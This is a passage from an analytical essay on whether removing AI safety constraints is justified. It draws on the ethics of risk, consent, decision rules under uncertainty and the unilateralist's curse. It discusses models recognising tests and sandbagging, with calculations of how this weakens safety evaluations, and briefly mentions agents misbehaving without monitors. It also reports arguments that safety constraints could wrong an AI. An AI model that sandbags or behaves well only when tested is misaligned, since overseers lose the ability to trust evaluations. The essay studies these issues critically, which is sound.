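Paying the people at risk is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk describes how economists infer a value of life from the payments people accept. Someone who would accept $400 to take a 1-in-10,000 risk of death values a life at $4 million. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk would cost $4 per person, or $32 billion for eight billion people. A 1% risk would cost $320 trillion, more than twice what the world produces in a year. Since poor people accept lower payments, the method would also make it cheaper to endanger them. Paying only the victims afterwards may be impossible, though it seems fairer, because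 they may never find out which model an attacker used, and extinction would leave nobody to pay.

Another approach is to judge the choice separately from its result. In her essay *Imposing Risks*, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that turning on the stove was permissible but that she ought not to have caused the death. On this view, a developer that causes a death by removing safety constraints has done something it ought not to have done, however unlikely the death was. This is uncomfortable because the developer could have avoided causing the death only by forgoing a permissible act.

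According to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek's book judges a risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person, who has a duty to investigate before acting. Oberdiek rejects Thomson's reliance on how things turn out. His standard gives developers clearer guidance than hers. Under it, a company that releases an untested model can't defend itself by saying it had no evidence of danger.

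### Normal and abnormal outcomes

Smith looks for the answer in what we mean by risk. He imagines a man who picks a six-chamber revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. The stranger's chance of dying is one in 600,000. A bystander could still rightly use force to stop the man, but nobody may use force to stop a neighbour from making toast. Nozick thought roulette differs from driving because roulette has no social value and isn't a normal part of life. Smith doubts this, since making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone did it.

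Smith's own account is that the bullet has to be in some chamber, so the stranger's death would need no further explanation. If making toast kills a neighbour, something else must explain it, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. He proposes that people have a right against risks of the first kind, where harm would be one of the normal outcomes of the act, even if it is improbable.

By this test, publishing a model that is good at hacking infringes people's rights, because nobody would be puzzled if a criminal used it. The test's results also change as people learn more. The break-in at Hugging Face came as a surprise, which suggests the outcome was abnormal. Now that OpenAI has disclosed many other cases of misbehaving agents, a developer that ran a similar agent without a monitor could not claim to be surprised if it misbehaved.

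A test that ignored probability would be too strict, since a harmful outcome can be normal and still be extremely unlikely. Smith allows that people might have rights against both probable risks and normal risks, but that would bring back the problem of setting a limit.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right that others not expose us to risk, and asks what can override it. The usual answer, a greater benefit to someone, lets a company endanger one person to please another. Requiring a greater benefit to the person at risk is too strict, because it would rule out strangers' driving, which endangers me without benefiting me. But if I may drive too, we all gain. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different kinds of risk, as when I accept fumes from a factory that supplies you and you accept fumes from one that supplies me.

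He then adds a fairness requirement, because a society might give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were barely better off than they would be on their own. His final rule permits exposing a person to a risk only if the risk is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits that person.

This seems to me the most useful of these answers for judging a removal, because it requires the developer to consider who gains and who loses. In the earlier hospital example, the well-protected hospitals gained most and the weaker ones lost most, which is unfair even if total gains equal total losses. The developer could make this fairer by paying for repairs at the weaker hospitals before publishing the model.

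Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it has gaps. Almost everyone gains something from modern technology, so a developer could claim that any release is part of a package that benefits everyone. The developer should have to show this for the release in question. People who accept one risk today also have to wait for the benefits of other risks, and they will never receive them if the first risk kills everyone.

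### One chance in a million for everyone

Häggström's release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has an expected death toll of 8,000. Another release would have the same expected toll if it gave each of eight billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, perhaps from attacks by criminals on scattered victims. The second release would almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people, while Häggström's would kill either everyone or no one. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk would permit both or rule out both.

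Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. They compare complaints one person at a time, without adding them up, so a million people's headaches never outweigh one person's death. They disagree about whether to assess complaints before or after the outcome is known.

A person's complaint against a risk, judged before anyone is harmed, shrinks with the probability of harm. Air travel exposes people on the ground to a tiny risk from falling aircraft, but most of them gain more from flying than they lose from that risk, so they have little to complain about beforehand. Someone killed by a falling aircraft has a much stronger complaint afterwards, because they lost their life so that others could travel. Judging by that complaint seems to rule out air travel. But judging only beforehand could justify killing a few people,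 chosen by lottery, for their organs, provided that the lottery improved everyone's chances of survival.

Suppose two AI releases each bring everyone a modest convenience, worth slightly more to them than avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death. The first exposes each person to that risk separately, while the second has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone together. Before the releases, nobody has a good complaint against either. Afterwards, about 8,000 people will have died from the first for others' convenience, while the second will almost certainly leave nobody with a complaint. A contractualist who discounts complaints by the chance that anyone will have them should therefore object far more to the first release.

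Many people will think this is backwards, since only the shared risk threatens humanity's survival. One reason in its favour is that nobody profits from anyone else's death when the risk is shared. But human extinction would involve a loss beyond the eight billion individual deaths, and a theory built from individual complaints has trouble accounting for that further loss. A contractualist who refuses to discount complaints at all would reject both releases, and so would again treat them alike.

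| Test | Separate risks | One shared risk | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 8,000 | 8,000 | Neither |
| Expected deaths, plus the loss of future generations | 8,000, with little effect on humanity's survival | 8,000, plus a one-in-a-million chance of losing all future generations | Shared |
| A limit on each person's risk | One in a million | One in a million | Neither |
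| Contractualism before the fact | A very weak complaint from everyone | A very weak complaint from everyone | Neither |
| Contractualism after the fact, discounted by the chance that anyone dies | A complaint at almost full strength | A complaint at one-millionth of its strength | Separate |
| Smith's test of normal outcomes | Infringes everyone's rights, since some deaths are normal and anyone could be a victim | Depends on how the disaster would come about | Depends on the case |

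### Asking people first

Anyone applying these tests judges a risk on behalf of the people who bear it. The alternative is to ask those people whether they consent. Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He argues that democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and that neither condition currently holds.

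Requiring everyone's consent to a project that affects the whole world would amount to a ban, because a single objector could stop it. Hansson points out that the same rule would let you veto my driving and let me veto your coal fire, until nobody could do anything.

A majority vote avoids this stalemate, but it isn't consent in the medical sense. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the other patients on the ward approve. If 70% of the world accepted a dangerous release, 2.4 billion people would still face it against their will or without having given an opinion. The vote would still matter as evidence that a small elite had not decided for everyone, but it raises separate questions about who has the authority to decide. People can't vote on every removal of a safety constraint, so broad consent makes more sense for general rules and for exceptional steps such as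 building superintelligence.

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement whose worst position was least bad, while John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected value. If removing safety constraints would benefit everyone but kill one person in a million, Harsanyi's method accepts it when the benefit per person is worth more than a millionth of a life. Rawls designed his method for whole societies, and it may give no answer here, because some people die young with or without the removal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry concludes that such thought experiments add little to the assessment of real risks. I agree, because the answer depends on how cautious we imagine the people to be.

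### Leaving a safeguard out and taking one away

Many deontologists think doing harm is worse than allowing it. A developer that never added a safeguard might therefore claim that it only allowed harm, while someone who removed one did harm.

Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) gives two examples that help to test whether removing a safeguard does harm or allows it. In one, a boy with his finger in a leaking dike gets bored and leaves, and the town floods. In the other, a worker seals a pipe that is leaking poison, then returns a year later and removes the seal. McMahan thinks that the boy lets people die, because his help required continuing effort, but that the worker kills them, because the seal would have held without him. By this standard, switching off a monitoring system that costs money every day is closer to allowing harm, while removing a model's refusals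 is closer to doing harm, because they need no upkeep.

But a developer, unlike the boy or the worker, created the danger. A carmaker that sells cars without brakes can't say that it merely failed to protect pedestrians. Likewise, the developer of a dangerous model imposes a risk whether it leaves out a safeguard or removes one. The difference between omitting and removing a safeguard matters more for outsiders. A researcher who declines to invent a new filter lets a danger continue, whereas a hobbyist who removes a published model's refusals and shares the altered model adds to the danger.

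Removing a safeguard can still be worse in one respect, because people may have come to rely on it. If hospitals have put off replacing old machines because the available models refuse to attack them, a sudden removal leaves the hospitals unprepared. The developer could reduce this wrong by giving them notice.

### Harm that nobody intends

Almost nobody who removes a safeguard intends the harm that follows. According to the doctrine of double effect, harm that is foreseen but not intended can be easier to justify than intended harm. Under this doctrine, a pilot may bomb an arms factory knowing that a few civilians nearby will die, but may not bomb civilians to frighten the enemy. The foreseen harm must still be proportionate to the good the act achieves.

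Huemer considers whether the doctrine could solve the problem of risk. People usually know what they intend, even when they don't know what will happen, so an absolute ban on intending harm to the innocent would not stop them from driving. But the ban leaves some cases unresolved. Suppose a company uses an AI agent without safeguards to disable a server that is attacking it. The server may belong to criminals or to an innocent firm whose machine they have hijacked. The company intends to harm the server's owner, so it still has to decide what chance of harming an innocent party is acceptable.

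The doctrine clearly condemns anyone who removes a safeguard in the hope that an accident will frighten the world into a ban, because the victims' deaths would be part of the plan. For other removals, good intentions are only a limited excuse. Smith imagines a man who plays low-risk Russian roulette on a stranger in exchange for toast. He only wants the toast, but he is hardly better than someone who does want to endanger the stranger. Similarly, a developer that removes a monitor to meet a launch date has no ill will towards anyone, but it still needs a good enough reason for the risk.

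### Other people's crimes

People who choose to commit crimes would cause most of the harm feared from published models. Eric Hartford, a programmer who publishes models without refusals, ends *Uncensored Models* (2023) by telling readers that they are responsible for what they do with such models, as they would be with a knife or a lighter. A long legal tradition supports this view, holding that one person's free and deliberate act can break the link between an earlier person's act and the harm.

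A user who does harm with a model is responsible for it, but that doesn't free the developer who released the model from blame. A pharmacist who gives poison to anyone who asks shares the blame for a murder committed with it, though the murderer is no less guilty. The number of recipients also matters. A shop that sells one kitchen knife can reasonably assume that the customer is honest, and a developer could trust any one user in the same way. But if 100,000 people download a model and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of using it to kill, the probability that at least one does is about 63%, so the developer has no reason to trust them all.

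Smith suggests that people are less responsible for harm that could happen only through unusual outside factors. This would partly excuse the publisher of a translation model if a criminal found an ingenious way to kill with it. It would hardly excuse the publisher of a model that can break into hospital computer systems, especially when others predictably remove such models' refusals within days. A publisher's responsibility should also depend on how much the release added to what criminals could already do, and on how burdensome it would have been to prevent the misuse.

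### The user's freedom

Hartford also argues for removing refusals on the basis of rights. He accepts that a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. But he says refusals in most models reflect American popular culture and one company's politics, and that every religious and political group deserves a model that suits it. He also argues that refusals obstruct lawful work, such as writing a novel whose villains do terrible things. Finally, he thinks owners should control their own machines, so a model on his computer should answer his questions just as his toaster toasts when he wants it to.

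Much of this is persuasive. Refusing to write a villain's speech protects nobody, and people with unpopular views have good reason not to want a few companies deciding what a model will discuss. Hartford is also right that wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one.

Comparing an AI model to a toaster understates the risk to other people, because toasters endanger the neighbours only through freak accidents. Cars are more dangerous to others, and owning one doesn't entitle anyone to take out the brakes and drive through town. A model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself also does far more than satisfy curiosity.

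Respect for different values supports changing the refusals that people disagree about. Christians and Muslims, or Democrats and Republicans, may want different answers about religion and politics, but none of them needs help making a pandemic virus. Hartford argues that a group can build its own rules only on top of a model that has none. Starting with no rules may be convenient, but a group could also start from a model that keeps the few refusals almost everyone accepts.

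His argument from ownership also covers only what people may do with a model they already have. It doesn't show that a developer should publish a model, or that an owner may give altered copies to strangers.

Hartford later asked GPT-4 to argue against his essay and then for it, and published the results as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. One argument in his favour was that the law should punish misuse and leave the technology alone, as it punishes dangerous drivers without banning cars. But drivers also need licences, and their cars carry number plates so that the police can find them. Punishment afterwards works well enough when the damage is limited and someone can identify the culprit. Hartford's case is therefore strong for a small model that writes explicit fiction, but weak for a model that could help an anonymous user kill thousands of people.

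### Whether constraints could wrong the AI

Another rights-based argument for removal concerns the AI itself. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if an AI had the moral standing of a person, nobody should design it to be perfectly safe and obedient, because people with self-respect sometimes put their own interests first. He thinks making the AI enjoy its service would not solve this, just as contentment would not justify creating a race of slaves.

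Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024) that if developers create systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep people safe without mistreating those systems. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims reach a somewhat milder conclusion in *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025). They point out that several safety measures, including confinement, deception, surveillance and altering a mind, would raise ethical questions if used on humans.

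These arguments apply only if an AI has moral standing, and nobody knows whether any current system does, so the problem of risk arises here too. If any chance of wronging an AI violated its rights, developers could hardly switch any system off. But a modest chance might justify easy precautions, such as not giving a system distressing tests without good reason.

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. His concern is reasonable, because a company could blame its model for harm that the company should have prevented. But people might still be able to wrong an AI that is not a legal person, as they can wrong animals that are not legal persons.

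Even if an AI had full moral standing, that would not justify removing most of its safeguards. People with rights must still accept quarantine when infectious, and nobody has a right to help a stranger make a biological weapon. A filter that blocks such help would be unlikely to wrong an AI. Permanent confinement or repeated retraining would be harder to defend. Bradley and Saad note that not creating such systems is the simplest solution but may be unrealistic.

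Removing safeguards would also be a poor way to free an AI. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy, retrain or delete it, and removing its refusals takes away its ability to decline their requests.

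## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

Whether removing a safety constraint is worth the danger, and whether it wrongs the people exposed to that danger, depends largely on how likely it is to end in disaster. The ambulance service faces a known risk because it can use its crash records to list the possible outcomes and give each a rough probability. The developer of a very capable AI system has no record of catastrophes, so it faces deep uncertainty, which means that nobody can give well-founded probabilities to the outcomes.

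The developer may also be unsure which moral theory is right, and better forecasts wouldn't help with that. Two engineers could agree that a release has a 1% chance of killing a thousand people and still disagree about whether taking that risk is permissible.

### How far estimates of catastrophe diverge

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question, and their answers clustered around 10%. That agreement is poor evidence for the figure because, as Kauk points out, the models' answers probably reflect published polls of humans.

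The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The median expert thought smaller disasters were much more likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

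Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of about 50% from the audience at a Harvard event. Researchers had answered nearly the same question with 5%, though people who attend such events are probably more worried than most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01% (AI scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). People inside the laboratories disagree too. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Anthropic's head of alignment, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and an OpenAI researcher who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development.

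Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Survey wording also affects what people report. In UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, more than 4,000 researchers answered an open question about what worried them most about AI, and their answers gave a very different picture from surveys that ask about extinction.

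Discussion has done little to narrow disagreement about AI risk. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried forecasters and sceptics barely changed their views after debating each other. Their estimates were about 20 percentage points apart, and they expected that resolving one of their most important short-term disagreements would narrow that gap by only about one point. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI to analyse the arguments of guests on a popular podcast, including LeCun and Yampolskiy. The two agreed about what AI can do now and that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Today's evidence can't settle either point.

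People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe may still agree about what to do. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers who either race or follow a common rule. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to 5.8%. If racing carries only a 25% chance, the rule lowers it to 3.8%. The benefit is much smaller in the second case, but the rule still makes people much safer.

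### What safety tests can show

Developers try to narrow the range by testing each model before release. Häggström doubts that this will work for very capable systems. No finite set of tests can cover everything users will try, and users of leading models keep finding new abilities for months after release. Even on a single task, a clean record is weak evidence against rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in a thousand.

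A model may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over, or hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Häggström points out that this makes testing circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive the testers. When OpenAI updated its testing framework in April 2025, it listed sandbagging among the abilities it did not yet test for. In the more recent test in which OpenAI offered its models bait to attack, Astra never attacked it, but a dangerous model that could tell bait from a real target would have got the same score.

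Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that the test catches 80% of dangerous models and passes every safe one. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 safe ones and 20 dangerous ones would pass, so a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 20 ÷ 920, or 2.2%. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise that they are being tested and behave safely, 60 dangerous models pass, and the chance falls only to 6.3%. If all of them do, it stays at 10%. The developer can't easily tell which case applies, because a dangerous model that behaves safely during the test gets the same result as a safe one.

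### One choice under several rules

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities. The invented payoffs below show how the rules differ. Higher numbers are better, and the columns describe how dangerous the system turns out to be.

| Choice | Harmless | Moderately harmful | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 10 | −20 | −1,000 |
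| Release with safeguards | 8 | 2 | −300 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system is harmless, the safeguards reduce its value by a fifth because they block useful work. If it is catastrophic, they prevent 70% of the loss, perhaps by stopping seven out of ten disasters.

| Rule | What the developer compares (without safeguards, with them, withhold) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The worst payoff of each choice: −1,000, −300, 0 | Withhold |
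| Least regret | The most each choice could fall short of the best one available: 1,000, 300, 10 | Withhold |
| Equal chances | The average of the three payoffs: −337, −97, 0 | Withhold |
| Best case | The best payoff of each choice: 10, 8, 0 | Release without safeguards |

To minimize regret, the developer looks at each column separately. If the system is harmless, withholding it forgoes 10 points. If it is catastrophic, releasing it without safeguards loses 1,000 points that withholding would have saved. The developer then picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

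Each rule has a serious weakness. The worst-case rule ignores probability, so a developer using it would withhold the system even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. The regret rule depends on which options are listed, so adding one can change the ranking of the others. The equal-chances rule depends on how the developer divides up the outcomes. If the developer listed 40 kinds of harmless outcome instead of one, the rule would favor release with safeguards. The best-case rule ignores the danger.

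Expected value avoids these problems but needs probabilities. Suppose that moderate harm is impossible and that catastrophe has probability p. Release with safeguards beats withholding if

8 × (1 − p) > 300 × p

which means that p must be below 8/308, or about 2.6%. Removing the safeguards gains another 2 points if the system is harmless and loses another 700 if it is catastrophic. It is therefore worthwhile only if

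2 × (1 − p) > 700 × p

which means that p must be below 2/702, or about 0.3%. By these standards, the developer should release the model that passed the reliable test, at 2.2%, but only with safeguards. It should withhold the model that might have recognised the test, at 6.3%. To bring a 10% risk low enough to justify removal, the test would have to catch more than 97% of dangerous models.

The possibility of moderate harm makes removal even harder to justify. An unguarded release does 22 points worse than a guarded one if the system is moderately harmful, and only 2 points better if it is harmless. If the chance of moderate harm is above one in twelve, the developer should keep the safeguards even if catastrophe is ruled out.

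The surveys cover the risk from all AI over decades, but the developer needs p, the risk from one release. Getting p from the surveys requires knowing the release's share of the total risk, which is also unknown. If the total is 10%, a single unguarded release stays below the 0.3% limit only if it accounts for less than about one thirty-fifth of that risk. If the total is 2%, the release could account for up to a seventh.

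A developer might know only that p lies between 0.1% and 10%. Removal is the best choice if p is 0.1%, release with safeguards is best if it is 1%, and withholding is best if it is 10%. A cautious developer could judge each choice by its lowest expected value in the range, which favours withholding. But the decision would then depend entirely on the most pessimistic estimate, so the developer would need a good reason for including it.

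The zeros in the bottom row are also questionable, because another company might release a similar system. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival releases an unguarded version if this developer withholds. Suppose also that a guarded release would prevent this by taking the rival's customers. The expected payoffs of withholding become 5, −10 and −500, and release with safeguards is then the best choice under both the worst-case and least-regret rules. If the rival would go ahead anyway, its release adds the same danger to every row, and this argument for a guarded release fails. The worst-case rule does not favour an unguarded release in either case, because its −1,000 is the lowest number in the table.

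### Precaution

Many people respond to uncertainty about a serious danger with the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, uncertainty is no excuse for delaying precautions. Few people would dispute this, but it leaves open how much precaution is enough, so a developer could claim to satisfy it with a modest filter. In the strong form, nobody may take a step that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it won't.

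The usual objection to the strong form is that it forbids precautions too. Withholding a model might leave flaws in hospital computers that the model would have found, and the filters on closed models slowed the investigators at Hugging Face. If every choice might cause serious harm, the strong form rules out all of them. Its defenders can limit it to catastrophes from which nobody could recover. Only the two releases in the table risk anything that bad. But if a powerful AI might also prevent a deadly pandemic, withholding it carries a catastrophic risk too, and the developer still has to compare probabilities.

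Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, discusses a version of the principle under which a decision-maker should avoid any policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. She thinks it may fail to restrain AI because it doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each choice or to a whole series. As with Aaronson's 2%, each release could stay under the limit while the series went far over it. The limit is also likely to be vague, so no single release will seem to cross it.

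Vredenburgh compares the gradual build-up of danger to banks running down their cash reserves. For years nothing went wrong because a bank in trouble could borrow from the others, but eventually reserves fell so low that a shock could bring down the whole system. Central banks now test how well banks would cope with such shocks, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to find ways to measure how vulnerable societies are to AI. She doubts that politicians will choose to consider the whole series, given how they have handled climate change. But there is a good reason to do so for published weights, because old models stay in circulation and each release adds to the existing danger.

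### The value of being able to change course

The payoff table doesn't reflect that a developer can release a withheld system later but can't recall published weights. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% and moderate harm is impossible. Releasing the system immediately with safeguards has an expected value of 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 300, or 1.84 points. If the developer first runs a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems, and withholds any system that fails, the expected value rises to 0.98 × 8 − 0.004 × 300, or 6.64 points. Waiting is worthwhile unless the delay reduces the expected value by more than 4.8 points, even though immediate release looked better than never releasing.

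A higher risk is also tolerable if the system can be withdrawn. If the developer of a closed model could shut it down early enough to reduce the catastrophic loss from 300 to 100, the limit for release with safeguards would rise from 2.6% to 7.4%. Shutting it down wouldn't help if the disaster was over before anyone noticed it.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a similar case for keeping choices open. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for it. Someone who thinks a slowdown is probably unnecessary could still support this, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. But waiting also brings irreversible losses, including the deaths that dominate Bostrom's calculations.

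### Tiny probabilities and the distant future

The limits of 2.6% and 0.3% depend on the assumption that a catastrophe is only 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If both catastrophic payoffs were 1,000 times worse, the limits would fall to about one in 37,500 for release with safeguards and one in 350,000 for release without them. If the loss includes all future generations, the tolerable risk can fall almost to zero.

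This reasoning becomes absurd if taken far enough. Häggström points out that even crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He thinks the chance is greater than 1 in 10³⁰. The largest estimates of how many people might ever live are so high that even that chance gives an expected death toll in the trillions, so by this reasoning nobody should ever cross a street. Philosophers can avoid this conclusion by ignoring probabilities below some minimum or by capping how bad an outcome can be considered, but any particular minimum or cap is hard to justify.

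Most published estimates for advanced AI are much larger than that. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) notes that reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without knowing how worried he ought to be. People routinely insure against risks of one in a thousand. For a small change to an ordinary chatbot, however, any figure for extinction risk would be little more than a guess, and the decision should be based on the change's more familiar harms.

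A more radical objection is that nobody can know the long-run effects of anything, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. A published model might help criminals attack a hospital, the attack might lead to a treaty, and the treaty might prevent a war or help a dictator. A developer can't assume that such possibilities cancel out. They would if they were equally likely under every choice, but there are particular reasons to expect both good and bad effects from each choice, and no reliable way to weigh them.

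Cluelessness doesn't support removal, though. It casts as much doubt on the hope that an early accident will frighten humanity into caution as on the fear that a release will eventually lead to disaster. The more immediate effects of removal are much easier to predict, and so are some of the long-term effects of extinction, since no one would be left to recover from it.

### When the moral theory is uncertain too

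Suppose a developer is confident that moderate harm is impossible and that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%. The expected value of release is then 8.99 points without safeguards and 7.69 with them, so removing them is better by 1.3 points on this measure. But the developer is only 60% confident in consequentialism, and gives the other 40% to a deontological theory under which release with safeguards is permissible but release without them wrongs everybody it endangers.

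If the developer follows only the theory it finds most likely, it will remove the safeguards and ignore a 40% chance of doing something seriously wrong for a small gain. It could instead weight each theory's verdict by its confidence in that theory, as it would weight outcomes by their probability. The expected gain from removal is then 0.6 × 1.3, or 0.78 points. If wronging people in this way is as bad as losing 2 points, which is only a quarter of the value of a harmless guarded release, the expected loss is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points, and the developer should keep the safeguards.

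Weighting moral theories by confidence is also difficult because deontologists don't assign numbers to wrongs and might reject any common scale for comparing theories. If a theory treated a wrong as infinitely bad, even slight confidence in that theory would settle every decision involving that wrong.

A vote between the theories needs only their rankings. Suppose each theory gives two votes to its first choice and one to its second, and the developer multiplies these by its confidence in that theory. If the deontologist ranks guarded release first and withholding second, guarded release beats removal by 1.4 to 1.2. But a stricter deontologist who put withholding first would take votes from guarded release, and removal would win with 1.2 against 1.0 for guarded release and 0.8 for withholding. It would be strange if stronger moral objections made removal easier to justify, so this kind of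 vote is a poor guide here.

Removing a safety constraint can be justified despite moral uncertainty when the moral objections to it are weak. Letting a model write a villain's speech, for example, harms nobody, and a theory that values users' freedom supports it. Removing safeguards from a model that can attack hospitals is much harder to justify this way, because the objections are serious and the developer could get most of the benefit with the safeguards on. The developer would have to be very confident both in a moral theory that permits the removal and in its own estimate of the risk.

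### The Trinity test and the burden of proof

Scientists faced a similar choice in 1945. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Manhattan Project's Trinity test, some uncertainty remained about whether it would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The physicists thought this very unlikely, and three of them studied it more closely. Häggström recounts that their report supported this view but ended with a warning that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". The final report is dated 1946, after the test, but the physicists had no better experimental evidence when they went ahead in July 1945.

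The atmosphere did not ignite, and scientists now know that it couldn't have. That doesn't show that the decision was right, because the people who made it didn't know that at the time. They also had to allow for mistakes in their own calculations, which may account for most of the real danger when the calculated risk is tiny. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error, in which case the true risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure.

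Häggström sees a similarity between the physicists' report and the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". It released the model anyway, and no catastrophe followed. In one respect AI developers have a harder problem than the physicists did. The laws of nuclear physics don't change between tests, but developers have to assess the safety of each new AI model again, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

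Häggström thinks developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small. They know their systems best, they profit from releasing them, and the people they endanger usually have no way to investigate. The opposing view is that people should be free to act unless someone can show they will cause harm. That works well for most inventions, because the first accidents provide evidence and leave time to respond, but it works badly for irreversible harm, because the evidence may arrive too late.

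Still, nobody can prove that a system is perfectly safe, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. A more reasonable rule would require developers to show independent reviewers that the risk is below a limit set in advance, with stricter limits for worse outcomes. Someone who removes the refusals from a small model that writes fiction would have little to prove, while a company that wants to publish a model capable of attacking hospitals would have to keep the safeguards on until it had proved much more.

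## Who may decide, and whether rivals' conduct is an excuse

If developers must prove that their models are safe, someone has to judge the proof, and at present developers mostly judge their own. When several developers have similar models, the least worried one can decide for everyone, because the models' abilities become public as soon as one developer publishes.

### The unilateralist's curse

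*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers groups in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. Even if every member cares only about the common good, the group will take the step too often, because it takes only one member who overestimates its value. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid, since everyone else valued the item less.

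Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to publish the weights. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%, even though each is just as careful. If they all relied on the same safety test, their mistakes would tend to coincide and the chance would be closer to 10%.

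The curse is worst for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights or sharing a copy of a published model with its refusals removed. If 300 people can share such a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly thinking it harmless, the chance that at least one shares it is 95%.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that members of the group share their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each should allow for the curse in its own reasoning. To keep the total chance of a wrongful release at 10%, each of the five developers would have to cut its own chance to about 2%. They could instead all defer to a common rule or institution.

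A developer that knows what the others think has even more reason to hesitate. Suppose each developer is right 90% of the time, and the model is as likely to be safe as dangerous before anyone examines it. If one developer judges it safe and four judge it dangerous, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is dangerous. This holds only if the other four are judging the danger, since a company that keeps its model closed to protect its sales has provided no evidence about safety.

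The table shows how different voting rules would work for the five developers if each also had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous.

| Who must agree before anyone publishes | Chance of publishing a dangerous model | Chance of withholding a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity lets one overcautious or self-interested developer block a useful release. When safe and dangerous models are equally common, unanimity is better than a majority vote only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 47 times as bad as withholding a safe one. A ratio that high is plausible for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for one that writes crude fiction.

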